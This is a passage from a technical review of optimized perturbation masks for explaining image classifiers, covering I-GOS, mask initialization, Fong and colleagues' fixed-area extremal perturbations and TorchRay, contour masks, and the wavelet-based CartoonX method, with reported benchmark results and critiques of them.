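The number of steps mattered more. Bansal and colleagues tried 10, 150, 300 and 450 steps. For one photograph of a studio couch, the ResNet-50 mask looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at 289, 309, 319 and 449. The default of 300 falls in a noisy stretch, so a user who stopped there would have seen a different explanation from one who stopped at 379. The learning rate may be part of the reason. When a mask value's gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves the value by roughly 0.1 per step, so ten steps can take it from kept to removed.

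Bansal and colleagues averaged the insertion score over all images for each setting. Changing the number of steps caused 74 times as much variation in this average as changing the seed, and changing the blur width caused 16.6 times as much. These ratios overstate the difference for a single image, because random differences between seeds largely cancel out over 1,735 images, whereas stopping after 10 steps affects every image in a similar way.

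As blur width rose from 5 to 30 pixels, ResNet-50's masks became more scattered, while the masks for its robust version became smoother and more compact. The robust networks gave more stable results in every comparison of this method. Their masks had a structural similarity of about 0.95 between seeds, and the search settled within roughly 10 steps. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the ordinary network's irregular response to small edits, and no choice of penalty weights would remove it entirely. Explaining a robust network instead doesn't solve the problem for someone who uses the ordinary one. The robust versions were also much less accurate in this experiment, at 50.9% against 68.9% for GoogLeNet and 56.3% against 75.6% for ResNet-50.

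### Following integrated gradients

Some of the variation comes from the optimizer stopping at a poor mask. I-GOS keeps the loss and changes how the search moves. At each step it scales the current mask towards zero in 20 stages, computes the gradient of the score at each stage, and averages the results:

$$\nabla^{\mathrm{IG}} f_c(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(\tfrac{s}{S}m)\bigr)}{\partial m}, \qquad S = 20$$

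The average reflects what happens when much more of the image is missing, so it can point towards a large drop that the ordinary gradient cannot show. The gradients of the two penalties are unchanged.

On the image of two Pomeranians, an ordinary deletion search stalls before it changes anything. A search that uses the averaged gradient begins to fade both dogs, because that gradient is about 0.17 for each dog, more than the penalty of 0.1 per dog.

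The step still has to be large enough, because in this example the loss does not drop below its starting value until both dogs have faded by more than 0.2. I-GOS uses a backtracking line search, which tries a large step first and shrinks it until the loss falls enough or the step reaches a minimum size. Replacing the line search with a fixed step size lowered the insertion score on VGG19 with 28 by 28 masks from 0.570 to 0.540.

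I-GOS reached a lower total loss than the original search at all three pairs of weights, with 0.610 against 0.679 at the heaviest pair. Both searches minimized the same loss, so the original search had stopped before finding the best masks. In one of the group's examples, the original search highlighted a person instead of the yawl (a sailing boat) it was supposed to explain, and in another it highlighted the grass around an impala.

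For ResNet-50 with 28 by 28 masks, I-GOS averaged 13 steps and 5.7 seconds per image, while the original search took up to 500 steps and 14.7 seconds. I-GOS saved proportionally less time than steps because each of its steps computes 20 gradients. Its developers have no proof that it converges, and they report that it still sometimes stops at a local optimum.

### Choosing where the search starts

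Other researchers have changed the starting mask. Wagner and colleagues start from random values between 0.99 and 1 when the search begins with the intact photograph, and between 0 and 0.01 when it begins with a blank one. The small random differences break ties, such as when a photograph shows two equally useful dogs. *NeuroMask* (2019) starts from uniform random values, so the mask looks like white noise at first. In the published example, it was concentrated on the relevant part of the image by step 600.

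*SSplain* (2025), a method for classifiers of retinopathy of prematurity (an eye disease of premature babies), starts each mask value in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. With this start, 50 rounds of optimization gave sparser and smoother masks than 400 rounds from a mask of ones. But it also favours bright pixels before the network has influenced the mask. That may be reasonable for retinal photographs, and the paper recommends this start only for suitable uses.

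Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn (2025), in *Start Smart*, use the network's gradient instead. Their method, StartGrad, works in three steps:

1. Compute a plain gradient saliency map for the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels by their values in the map.
3. Set each mask value to the pixel's rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A pixel whose gradient is larger than 90% of the others starts at 0.9. Uendes and colleagues use ranks because a few gradients are far larger than the rest, and dividing by the maximum would leave almost every pixel near zero.

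They prove that this start has an expected loss no higher than that of a uniform random start, for a loss that combines the change in the output with an area penalty. Its expected loss is also no higher than that of a mask of ones if the penalty weight exceeds a threshold that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The proof assumes that the network is approximately linear near the input. This assumption is doubtful in the cases where the theorem applies, because a mask with an average value of 0.5 changes the image a great deal. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

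In those experiments, Uendes and colleagues explained ResNet-18's predictions for 500 ImageNet images and scored each mask on how well it preserved the prediction with little information. For pixel masks like Fong and Vedaldi's, StartGrad's median advantage over starting from a mask of ones was 2.09 after 50 steps, 0.72 after 100 and 0.33 after 300. Only the advantage at 50 steps was statistically significant. StartGrad therefore speeds up this search but does not clearly improve the final result.

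The gains were much larger for ShearletX, which applies the mask to a decomposition of the image into edges at different scales and directions. With a mask initialized from gradients, it took about 45 steps to match the typical score that a mask initialized to ones reached in 300, and its score was still much better at the end.

Uendes and colleagues also tried deliberately bad starting points. When they shuffled the gradient values, the search did about as well as from a uniform random start. When they reversed the ranking, so that the pixels with the largest gradients started lowest, the search never recovered. So a finished mask can still depend on its starting point after hundreds of steps. A gradient start carries over some of the gradient map's bias toward certain pixels, and comparing its result with that of a random start is a check that takes little compute.

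### Optimizing masks of every size

Singh and Namboodiri remove the area penalty by optimizing an ordering of the pixels instead of one mask. They call the ordering a schedule. From a single map $\tilde{m}$ they make 20 masks, $m_k = \sigma(\tilde{m} - t_k)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They choose each threshold $t_k$ so that the masks grow in equal steps up to the full image. In the preservation version, the loss is minus the sum of the 20 scores:

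$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{20} f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m_k)\bigr)$$

A pixel that appears early in the schedule also appears in every larger mask, so the loss rewards putting the strongest evidence first. The loss needs no weight to balance score against area because it counts every mask size equally, though a user who cares only about the smallest sufficient region might prefer to count small masks more heavily. Smoothness is still a setting, controlled by a Gaussian filter built into the mask.

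Singh and Namboodiri compared the schedule with gradient maps, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM on three sets of small images. It had the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared it with other optimized masks only by eye, on ImageNet photographs, so it is unclear whether removing the penalty gives a better mask than tuning it. In 2019, Fong and colleagues had instead replaced the area penalty with a fixed area that the mask has to fill.

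## Fixed-area extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues removed the area penalty from the loss and turned the area into a condition that every mask has to meet. The search keeps a set share of the image, such as 10%, and looks for the region of that size that gives the highest score. They call the result an extremal perturbation. If $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $a$ the share to keep and $\mathcal{M}$ a set of sufficiently smooth masks, the mask for area $a$ is

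$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\;\lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|}{\arg\max}\; f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m)\bigr)$$

The method also drops the smoothness penalty, because it searches only over smooth masks. The score is then the only quantity to maximize.

Fong and colleagues then sweep the area. They repeat the search for several values of $a$ and pick the smallest one whose mask reaches a set score $f_0$:

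$$a^* = \min\bigl\{a : f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m_a)\bigr) \ge f_0\bigr\}$$

They set $f_0$ to the logit of the original image, so the area $a^*$ is the smallest share of the image that scores as high as the whole image when the rest is blurred. The method also has deletion and hybrid versions.

Someone still has to choose the area, but it is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. A mask area of 10% means the same thing for every photograph and network, unlike a penalty weight of 0.0001.

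Fixing the area also lets the search find masks that an area penalty can miss. In the earlier photograph of two Pomeranians, each dog covered 150 of the 784 mask cells, and no penalty weight made a deletion search remove just one of them. With the area fixed at 150 cells, about 19% of the image, the search can remove one dog, and at 300 cells it can remove both.

### Sorting the mask to fix its area

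Gradient descent needs mask values that vary continuously between 0 and 1, which makes the mask's area ambiguous. Averaging the values gives an area of 30% for a mask that is 0.3 everywhere, but that mask blurs every pixel equally and selects nothing. One could instead count the values close to 1, but that requires a threshold, which is another setting to tune.

Fong and colleagues found a way around this by sorting. If a mask keeps three cells out of ten and removes the rest, its values in increasing order are always seven zeros and three ones, wherever the three cells are. The area loss measures how far the sorted mask is from that target list, $r_a$:

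$$R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2$$

Suppose the area is 0.3 and a mask has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and five zeros.

| | Five lowest | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted mask | 0 each | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Target | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 0 each | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

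Ten values of 0.3 add up to exactly the target of 3, yet their loss is $7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2 = 2.1$, more than five times that of the mask that adds up to 2.8. Only a mask with three ones and seven zeros has a loss of 0, so the loss pushes masks towards on-or-off values as well as towards the right size.

The derivative for each cell is twice the gap between its value and its target. The loss pushes the cell at 0.6 up because it is among the top three, and pushes the cell at 0.4 down because it is not. The loss does not depend on where the cells are, so the score determines the location, but the loss does reinforce the current ranking. If the cell at 0.4 holds better evidence than the cell at 0.6, the score's gradient has to be strong enough to overcome the area loss and reverse their order.

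The full objective is $f_c(\tilde{x}(m)) - \lambda R_a(m)$, which again includes a weight. Fong and colleagues argue that this weight differs from the old one because they make it as large as numerical stability allows. The mask then has to match the target area almost exactly, and once it does, the weight has little effect on which mask is chosen. Their released code averages the squared differences instead of adding them, which gives 0.038 and 0.21 for the two masks above. At the starting weight of 300, the penalties are about 11 and 63 points of logit. Class logits are in the tens in the examples that Fong and colleagues plot, so the penalty rules out the uniform mask.

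### Smooth masks that still reach 1

The usual way to smooth a mask is to replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which lowers the peak of any narrow region. For example, in a row of seven cells where only the middle one is 1, a kernel with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5 lowers the middle value to 0.5.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Weighted average | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 |
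| Max-convolution | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |

The average has to divide by the sum of the weights, which is 2, so the middle cell drops to 0.5. This conflicts with the area loss, which pushes the selected cells towards 1. Max-convolution multiplies by the same weights but takes the largest product instead of the average:

$$m(u) = \max_{v}\; k(u-v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the mask before smoothing and $k$ is the kernel. If the kernel equals 1 at its centre, every cell with $\bar{m}(u) = 1$ keeps the value 1.

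Max-convolution also limits how steeply the mask can change. Suppose the kernel changes by at most $K$ per pixel, and the largest product at pixel $u$ comes from cell $v$. At a neighbouring pixel, the product from $v$ is lower by at most $K$, and the maximum is at least that product. The mask can therefore fall by at most $K$ from $u$ to its neighbour, and swapping the two pixels shows that it can rise by at most $K$. In the example, the kernel and the smoothed mask both change by 0.5 per cell.

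The drawback is that only the winning cell affects the result, so every other cell gets a gradient of zero. Fong and colleagues therefore use a soft maximum, which is a weighted average of the products that strongly favours the large ones:

$$\mathrm{smax}_T(f) = \frac{\sum_u f(u)\,e^{f(u)/T}}{\sum_u e^{f(u)/T}}$$

A very high temperature $T$ gives the plain average of the products, and a temperature near 0 gives their maximum. The method uses about 1/20. Two products equal to 0.9 and 0.8 then have weights in the ratio 7.4 to 1, and the result is 0.888 instead of 0.9. The cell that gives the 0.8 still gets a usable gradient. The limit on steepness is guaranteed only for the true maximum, so the masks that the search produces respect it only approximately.

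### The search and what it costs

The procedure for one photograph is:

1. Prepare copies of the photograph at several blur widths, and choose an area.
2. Start from a coarse mask in which every value is 1.
3. Enlarge the coarse mask to the size of the photograph with the soft version of max-convolution.
4. Blur the photograph as the mask dictates, and run the network to get the class logit.
5. Subtract the weighted area loss, compute the gradient with respect to the coarse mask, and move its values a little in the direction that raises the result.
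6. Return to step 3 until the search has taken 1,600 steps.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and report the smallest area whose logit is at least that of the original photograph.

The optimizer is gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The area weight starts at 300 and doubles after one third and two thirds of the steps, reaching 1,200. The region can therefore move fairly freely at first but has to settle later.

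Optimizing masks for six areas at 1,600 steps each takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, 32 times the 300 in Fong and Vedaldi's search. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) say that optimized masks take about 20 seconds per explanation and regard this as a limit on their use. Processing several areas in one batch shortens the wait, but the network still has to process every image.

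### What the sweep shows

Sweeping the mask area gives a series of masks, which Fong and colleagues interpret as a ranking of the evidence. At 5% of the image area, the mask for a banjo keeps the fret board and the mask for an elephant keeps a tusk. At 20%, the masks cover more of the whole object. In photographs with several impalas or spiders, the larger masks include more of the animals. Fong and colleagues conclude that the foreground, or a distinctive part such as a dog's nose, is usually sufficient.

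This reading assumes that a larger mask contains more evidence. They tested this and found that, for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score rises with the area for every pair of areas below $a^*$. They take this as a sign that the network usually adds up evidence steadily.

The figure is less impressive than it looks, because many images pass the test automatically. If $a^*$ is 10%, the only smaller area in the sweep is 5%, so there is no pair to compare. Of the five photographs that illustrate the comparison of extremal masks with other methods, three have an $a^*$ of 10%. The other two have an $a^*$ of 20%, which leaves one pair to compare, 5% and 10%. The test also excludes areas above $a^*$, where the score can fall, as it did for the porcupine photograph.

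Fong and colleagues also applied a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the last. A map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned, and some methods based on backpropagation fail this check. The extremal masks for VGG16 changed substantially as more layers were randomized, though Fong and colleagues judged the change by eye. A method that optimizes the network's output directly should pass this check easily. Passing rules out masks that only trace the edges in the picture, but the masks could still be poor explanations.

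### The pointing game

An extremal mask is nearly on-or-off, so it has no single highest point to use in the pointing game. Fong and colleagues therefore add up the masks for four areas and blur the sum. A pixel that all four masks keep gets the highest value. The areas are 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% for PASCAL VOC and 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% for COCO, where objects are smaller.

The preprint's results use the preservation version and are averaged over three runs, while the conference version's results use the hybrid. The table gives accuracy in percent, and all columns except the last come from the preprint.

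| Images and network | Gradient | Excitation backprop | Contrastive excitation backprop | RISE | Grad-CAM | Extremal, preservation | Extremal, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16, all | 76.3 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| VOC, VGG16, difficult | 56.9 | 56.6 | 66.5 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| VOC, ResNet-50, all | 72.3 | 84.4 | 90.7 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
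| VOC, ResNet-50, difficult | 56.8 | 70.8 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 73.4 |
| COCO, VGG16, all | 37.7 | 39.8 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 51.5 | 53.4 |
| COCO, VGG16, difficult | 31.4 | 32.8 | 44.3 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| COCO, ResNet-50, all | 35.0 | 49.6 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| COCO, ResNet-50, difficult | 29.4 | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 46.9 |

Extremal masks are the best method only for VGG16 on VOC. Grad-CAM beats them in the other three pairings of dataset and network, and contrastive excitation backprop also beats them on ResNet-50. Both competitors need only one or two backward passes. Fong and colleagues reasonably call their method competitive. It does much better on COCO than Fong and Vedaldi's masks did, although those explained a different network, GoogLeNet.

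The choice of objective also affects accuracy. Switching from preservation to the hybrid raises accuracy by about two points for VGG16 on COCO but lowers it by more than five for ResNet-50 on the difficult VOC images. The conference version by Fong and colleagues copies RISE's scores from the original RISE paper, while the preprint reports new measurements. As a result, for ResNet-50 on VOC, the hybrid scores 2.6 points below RISE, but the preservation masks score 2.5 points above it.

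### Masks over hidden channels

The area loss only requires sorting the mask's values, so it also works on masks inside a network. Each channel in a hidden layer of a convolutional network maps where one learned filter responds to the image. Fong and colleagues masked a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels of 14 by 14 values, using one mask value per channel. A value of 0 switches the whole channel off. The search keeps a fixed number of channels and maximizes the class logit. Channels have no spatial order, so this mask doesn't need smoothing.

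They ran 300 optimization steps for each of 21 areas, from 1 channel to all 528, and again looked for the smallest number of channels that reaches the original logit. For a photograph of a Leonberger dog, 25 channels were enough. The other examples needed between 10 and 35, at most 7% of the layer.

A list of channel numbers is hard for a person to interpret, so Fong and colleagues used feature inversion, which searches for an image whose activations match a given pattern as closely as possible. They inverted both the full activations and the activations that the mask keeps, then compared the two images. The features that remain in the second image are the ones the selected channels encode.

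Averaging the masks of all validation images in a class shows which channels the network relies on most to recognize that class. The top channel was number 466 for chickadees and number 124 for African elephants, and the inverted images for these channels look specific to the class. Fong and colleagues did not test whether switching off channel 466 alone harms the recognition of chickadees, so the evidence for its importance comes from preservation masks and visual inspection. The preservation test also has an off-manifold problem, because a single silent channel is common but probably no photograph silences 500 at once.

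### How extremal the masks are

Fong and colleagues conclude from a single extremal mask that no smaller mask reaches the set score. Their formula states this for all masks, but it follows only for masks in the smooth set $\mathcal{M}$. Masks outside that set can score much higher with the same area. In the earlier linear example, where each of 50,176 pixels adds or subtracts 0.001, keeping 5,000 separate positive pixels raises the logit by 5, while a typical compact region of the same size changes it by only about 0.07.

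The conclusion also requires the search to find the best mask of each area, which gradient descent on a coarse grid cannot guarantee. If the search misses a 10% region that would have been enough, the method reports 20%. Running the network on the returned mask confirms that it reaches the score, but a smaller mask may exist, so $a^*$ is an upper limit on the smallest area that is enough to reach the score. The six-step sweep adds to the uncertainty, because a result of 20% leaves every area between 10% and 20% untested.

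Some evidence suggests that the search does miss better masks. In the sufficiency test on ViT-B/16 by Trędowicz and colleagues, the top 10% of pixels from extremal perturbations preserved far less of the class probability than the top 10% from SEAMS. That comparison isn't decisive, because SEAMS masks do not have to belong to the same smooth set and the test filled the removed pixels differently than either search did.

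Byra and Skibbe (2025) give more direct evidence in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*. They point out that each area needs a separate search from scratch, so the 5% and 10% masks for one photograph can select different regions. In the picture of two Pomeranians, the smaller mask might keep the left dog's face and the larger one the right dog. The sweep would then not show evidence in order of importance.

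Byra and Skibbe replace the grid of mask values with a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and outputs the mask value. They train it separately for each image, on areas between 2.5% and 20% at once, with the same area loss. Because one network produces all the masks, they grow more gradually as the requested area increases, and their actual size follows the requested size more closely. The method takes about three minutes of training per image and, as Byra and Skibbe acknowledge, uses one black box to explain another.

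Tests on ResNet-50 measured the share of each mask that lies inside the object. On 752 ImageNet images with exact object outlines, the average was 0.63 for extremal perturbations and 0.68 for the new method, compared with 0.58 for Grad-CAM and 0.36 for RISE. On 2,230 difficult VOC images with rough boxes, extremal perturbations scored 0.46 and the new method 0.44, but the difference was not statistically significant.

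Byra and Skibbe also found that training from different random starts could produce masks that did not overlap but looked equally plausible. They then added a penalty for overlap with earlier masks, which gave five separate masks for a photograph of a boat. Some covered parts of the boat, and others covered the water and the sky. On ImageNet, the share of the mask inside the object fell from 0.68 for the first mask to 0.42 for the second and 0.30 for the third. An extremal mask, like any single preservation mask, can therefore leave out other evidence, some of it in the background.

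### The settings that remain

Fong and colleagues write that their innovations "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". Sarpong and Commey likewise credit the hard area constraint with avoiding sensitivity to the penalty weight. The weights that trade score against area and smoothness have indeed gone, but a user still has to make many other choices. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, which Fong and Vedaldi developed with others, shows what they are. The defaults for an ordinary 224 by 224 image include:

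- a maximum blur width of 20 pixels, twice that of Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 masks;
- one mask value for every 7 pixels, which makes a grid of 32 by 32;
- a smoothing kernel with a width of 21 pixels;
- 800 steps, half as many as in the paper;
- a single area of 10%, unless the user supplies others.

Some of these settings determine how well the search solves its problem, and using more steps is a safe choice. The blur and the kernel change the problem itself. A stronger blur removes more information from the background, so the kept region may have to be larger to reach the same score.

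The kernel sets the size of the smallest region that a mask can keep. With the default kernel, one grid value of 1 becomes a soft disc about 46 pixels wide at half its maximum value, covering 3.3% of the image. The 1.8% area that Fong and colleagues use for COCO is smaller than this disc. A mask made with this kernel cannot isolate a bird's eye, however much the network depends on it.

The score threshold has a similar effect. A user who accepts 90% of the original logit will usually get a smaller region than one who requires all of it. Facebook's documentation also describes a second score, the class logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Like the softmax probability, this score can rise when the mask removes evidence for a rival class.

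The paper and the code also differ in ways that affect the result. In the code, the area weight grows by 0.35% per step and ends near 4,900 instead of the paper's 1,200, so the mask has to match its target area more closely. The kernels differ too, and the paper's formula increases with distance, presumably because a minus sign is missing.

The code measures the mask's area on a canvas of 260 by 260 pixels, which includes a margin around the photograph. A mask with a requested area of 10% can therefore cover about 13.5% of the photograph if it lies entirely inside it. This could be part of why Byra and Skibbe found a looser match between requested and actual areas for the original method.

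### TorchRay and later use

The code is part of TorchRay, a library that Fong and colleagues released with the paper. The library implements extremal perturbations, RISE, Grad-CAM, excitation backprop and several gradient methods, and includes scripts that reproduce published benchmark results. Having these methods in one library helps comparisons, because earlier papers had often used separate implementations of the same method.

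TorchRay's documentation groups extremal perturbations with the perturbation methods but describes them as falling between black-box and white-box methods. They don't depend on the network's architecture, but they need its gradient. A user who can only send images to a commercial service and read its outputs can't run them but could still use RISE.

Facebook archived the repository on 8 September 2021, and it has been read-only since. One open issue, from August 2020, is a report of a bug in the pointing-game evaluation of contrastive excitation backprop, one of the two methods that beat extremal masks on ResNet-50. It is unclear whether the bug affected the 2019 table. The licence permits only non-commercial use.

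Researchers have continued to use both TorchRay and the fixed-area idea. Byra and Skibbe took their VOC classifier and their selection of difficult images from TorchRay. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses TorchRay's implementations to compare methods on the pointing game, and classifies extremal perturbations as a white-box method. *Extremal Contours* (2025), which optimizes the outline of a region instead of a grid of values, has a version with a fixed target area and varies the area to check that its masks are in sensible places.

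## Masks built from contours, wavelets or segments

Max-convolution stops a mask from changing abruptly, but the search still sets about a thousand grid values individually. Another way to keep out stray patterns is to fix a set of building blocks before the search starts, such as closed curves, wavelets or segments of the photograph. The search then adjusts only how much of each block to use, so the mask can contain only patterns that some combination of blocks produces. This can exclude a stray swirl on the rim of a cup, but it can also prevent the mask from showing real evidence.

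### One closed curve

*Extremal Contours* describes the kept region by a centre and a radius that varies with direction. At angle $\theta$ the radius is

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + s\,\tanh\Bigl(\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}\Bigr)$$

The base radius $r_0$ gives a circle. Each complex number $w_k$ adds a wave that repeats $k$ times around it, so $k=2$ stretches the circle into an oval and $k=3$ gives it three lobes. The tanh function and the factor $s$ limit how far the curve can move from the circle. With $K=5$ the search adjusts 13 numbers (two for the centre, one for $r_0$ and ten for the waves), compared with 784 for Fong and Vedaldi's grid.

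For a pixel at distance $\rho$ from the centre, the mask value is

$$m = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(\tau\,[\rho - r(\theta)]\bigr)}$$

The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would keep the outside of the curve. The number $\tau$ sets how sharp the border is. Coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image. Suppose the curve lies 0.6 from the centre on the right and 0.4 from it at the top. At $\tau=100$, a pixel 0.55 to the right has a mask value of 0.99, and a pixel 0.55 above has a value close to 0. At $\tau=1$ the values are 0.51 and 0.46, so the gradient reaches every part of the image. The search uses this to find the object before it settles the border:

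1. Start with a circle of radius 0.5 in the middle of the image, which covers about 20% of it, and set $\tau=1$.
2. Make two edited images, one with everything outside the curve blurred and the other with the inside blurred.
3. Run the network on both and record their embeddings, the feature vectors that the network computes before its class scores.
4. Compute the loss, and adjust the 13 numbers to lower it.
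5. Raise $\tau$ towards 100 and return to step 2 until the loss stops falling, usually after about 1,000 steps.

The loss combines preservation and deletion. If $e_o$, $e_p$ and $e_d$ are the embeddings of the original, preserved and deleted images, and $\alpha$ is the share of the image inside the curve, it is

$$L = -\cos(e_p, e_o) + \cos(e_d, e_o) + \lambda_a \alpha + \lambda_r \sum_{k=1}^{K} k^2 |w_k|^2$$

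For waves of equal size, the last term is 25 times as large at $k=5$ as at $k=1$, which favours rounded shapes. The area weight $\lambda_a$ equals $1/(1-\cos(e_o,e_p))$, up to a limit of 5. It is 2 when the preserved image has a similarity of 0.5 to the original and reaches its limit at 0.8, so the curve starts to shrink strongly only once it contains enough to preserve the embedding. The fixed-area version replaces $\alpha$ with the distance between $\alpha$ and a target.

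The loss compares embeddings, so the contour shows which part of the image preserves the network's overall representation of it. Explaining one class, such as the tennis ball next to the Pomeranian, requires a different loss.

*Extremal Contours* compares its contour masks with Fong and colleagues' masks on 100 ImageNet images and 100 COCO images, using ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The table gives the relevance mass, the share of a map's total value that lies inside the labelled object.

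| Images and network | Extremal perturbation | Contour |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |

The contour scores highest in three of the four rows, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all of them. Relevance mass, like the pointing game, measures agreement with human labels, and people tend to draw regions that resemble a compact closed curve. The contour's results for faithfulness are weaker. Faithfulness should rise when changes to highly rated regions lower the score most. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it was 0.091 for the dense mask and 0.050 for the contour. On DINO, the main results give the contour 0.045, but the appendix gives −0.033 with an interval that includes zero. The claim that contours stay faithful on DINO therefore has little support.

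Having fewer parameters does not make the search faster, because passes through the network take most of the time. Optimizing a contour took 8.6 seconds per image on average, compared with 6.1 seconds for a dense mask.

The curve can only describe star-convex regions, in which a straight line from the centre to any point stays inside the region. This rules out a ring, a deep crescent or a mug with a visible gap in its handle. A single contour also encloses only one connected region. In the dogsled photograph, it can enclose the dog, the sled, or both along with the snow between them. Several contours can be used at once, with the mask taking the largest of their values at each pixel, but the user has to decide how many. *Extremal Contours* reports that even several contours capture elongated objects poorly, and that dense masks do better on fine-grained classes.

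The published settings also keep the curve at least 0.1 from its centre. On a 224-pixel image, this makes the region at least 22 pixels wide in every direction through the centre, so a contour around a thin pole would include a lot of sky.

### Few components under random replacement

The wavelet methods take their loss from Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. They call a set of input components relevant if the score barely changes when random values replace all the others. For a set $S$, the expected distortion is

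$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(f(x_0) - f(y)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $y$ equals the original input on $S$ and is random elsewhere. The rate-distortion function $R(\epsilon)$ is the size of the smallest set with a distortion of at most $\epsilon$. The name comes from data compression, where the rate is the length of the compressed file and the distortion is the error after unpacking it.

Suppose a classifier reads 100 binary inputs and outputs 1 only if the first two are both 1, as they are in the example being explained. Keeping both gives a distortion of 0. Keeping only one gives 0.25, because the other is 0 half of the time. Keeping neither gives 0.375, because the output is wrong three times out of four. So $R(0)=2$, $R(0.25)=1$ and $R(0.375)=0$, and the set never includes any of the other 98 inputs.

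Macdonald and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding the smallest set, or even one much closer to it in size than the full set of inputs. The proof covers the worst case, for binary inputs and for circuits that modest ReLU networks can compute, so the problem may be easier for the networks people want to explain. Still, the result explains why mask searches don't guarantee finding the smallest mask.

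They therefore let each component have a value between 0 and 1 and minimize $D(m) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$ by gradient descent. This is a preservation loss, but like SEAMS it also penalizes a rise in the score. They pass an approximate mean and variance through the network layer by layer instead of drawing many random replacements.

They tested the result with a variant of the insertion metric that starts from random images and records the distortion as pixels are restored. On handwritten digits, the distortion fell fastest with their method. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, it fell fastest with their method only while few pixels had been restored, and other methods did better later. Each result is an average over 50 images.

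This mask still has one value per pixel, so the formulation does not limit its shape. Applying the same loss to another representation of the input limits the shape. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) writes the input as $x = f(h)$, where $h$ can be any set of components, and applies the method to images, audio and simulations of urban environments.

### Masks on wavelet coefficients

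A wavelet transform rewrites an image as averages and differences at several scales. For a row of pixels 8, 6, 1, 1, the simplest version averages each pair to get 7 and 1, and halves the difference within each pair to get 1 and 0. The same step on 7 and 1 gives 4 and 3. The coefficients 4, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to rebuild the row. Setting the coefficient 1 to zero changes the row to 7, 7, 1, 1, which keeps the edge and loses the small variation on the left.

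*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents CartoonX, which optimizes a mask over an image's wavelet coefficients with the rate-distortion loss. It replaces removed coefficients with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and spread as the photograph's coefficients at that scale. Broad smooth areas need far fewer coefficients than fine detail, so the explanation looks like a simplified drawing of the photograph.

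Kolek and colleagues warn against reading the result as a heat map. Keeping a smooth patch adds almost nothing to the penalty, so its presence is weak evidence that the network needs it, whereas sharp detail that remains despite the penalty probably matters. In one photograph classified as a sports car, CartoonX blurred out another car and some dogs and kept the detail of the sports car. CartoonX shows the user the kept coefficients in grey, but during the search the network received them in colour, with noise in place of the rest.

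Kolek and colleagues use CartoonX to explain errors. A network labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture he seems to be holding a baby. They suggest that the network associates diapers with babies and with the way people hold them. This is plausible, but it relies on a person's reading of a blurred drawing, and the picture alone cannot establish that the network responds to the same resemblance. Editing the pose or the dog and measuring the diaper score would test the explanation.

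On 100 ImageNet images, CartoonX reached lower distortion with a sparser mask than the pixel version at every penalty weight tested. It took about 45 seconds per image, compared with 34 for the pixel version.

### Shearlets and invented edges

Ordinary wavelets come in three orientations, so a slanted edge requires many of them. Shearlets are elongated and come in many orientations, so they represent edges with fewer coefficients. ShearletX, from Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, masks shearlet coefficients. If $T$ is the shearlet transform and $u$ is noise matched to each scale and orientation, its loss is

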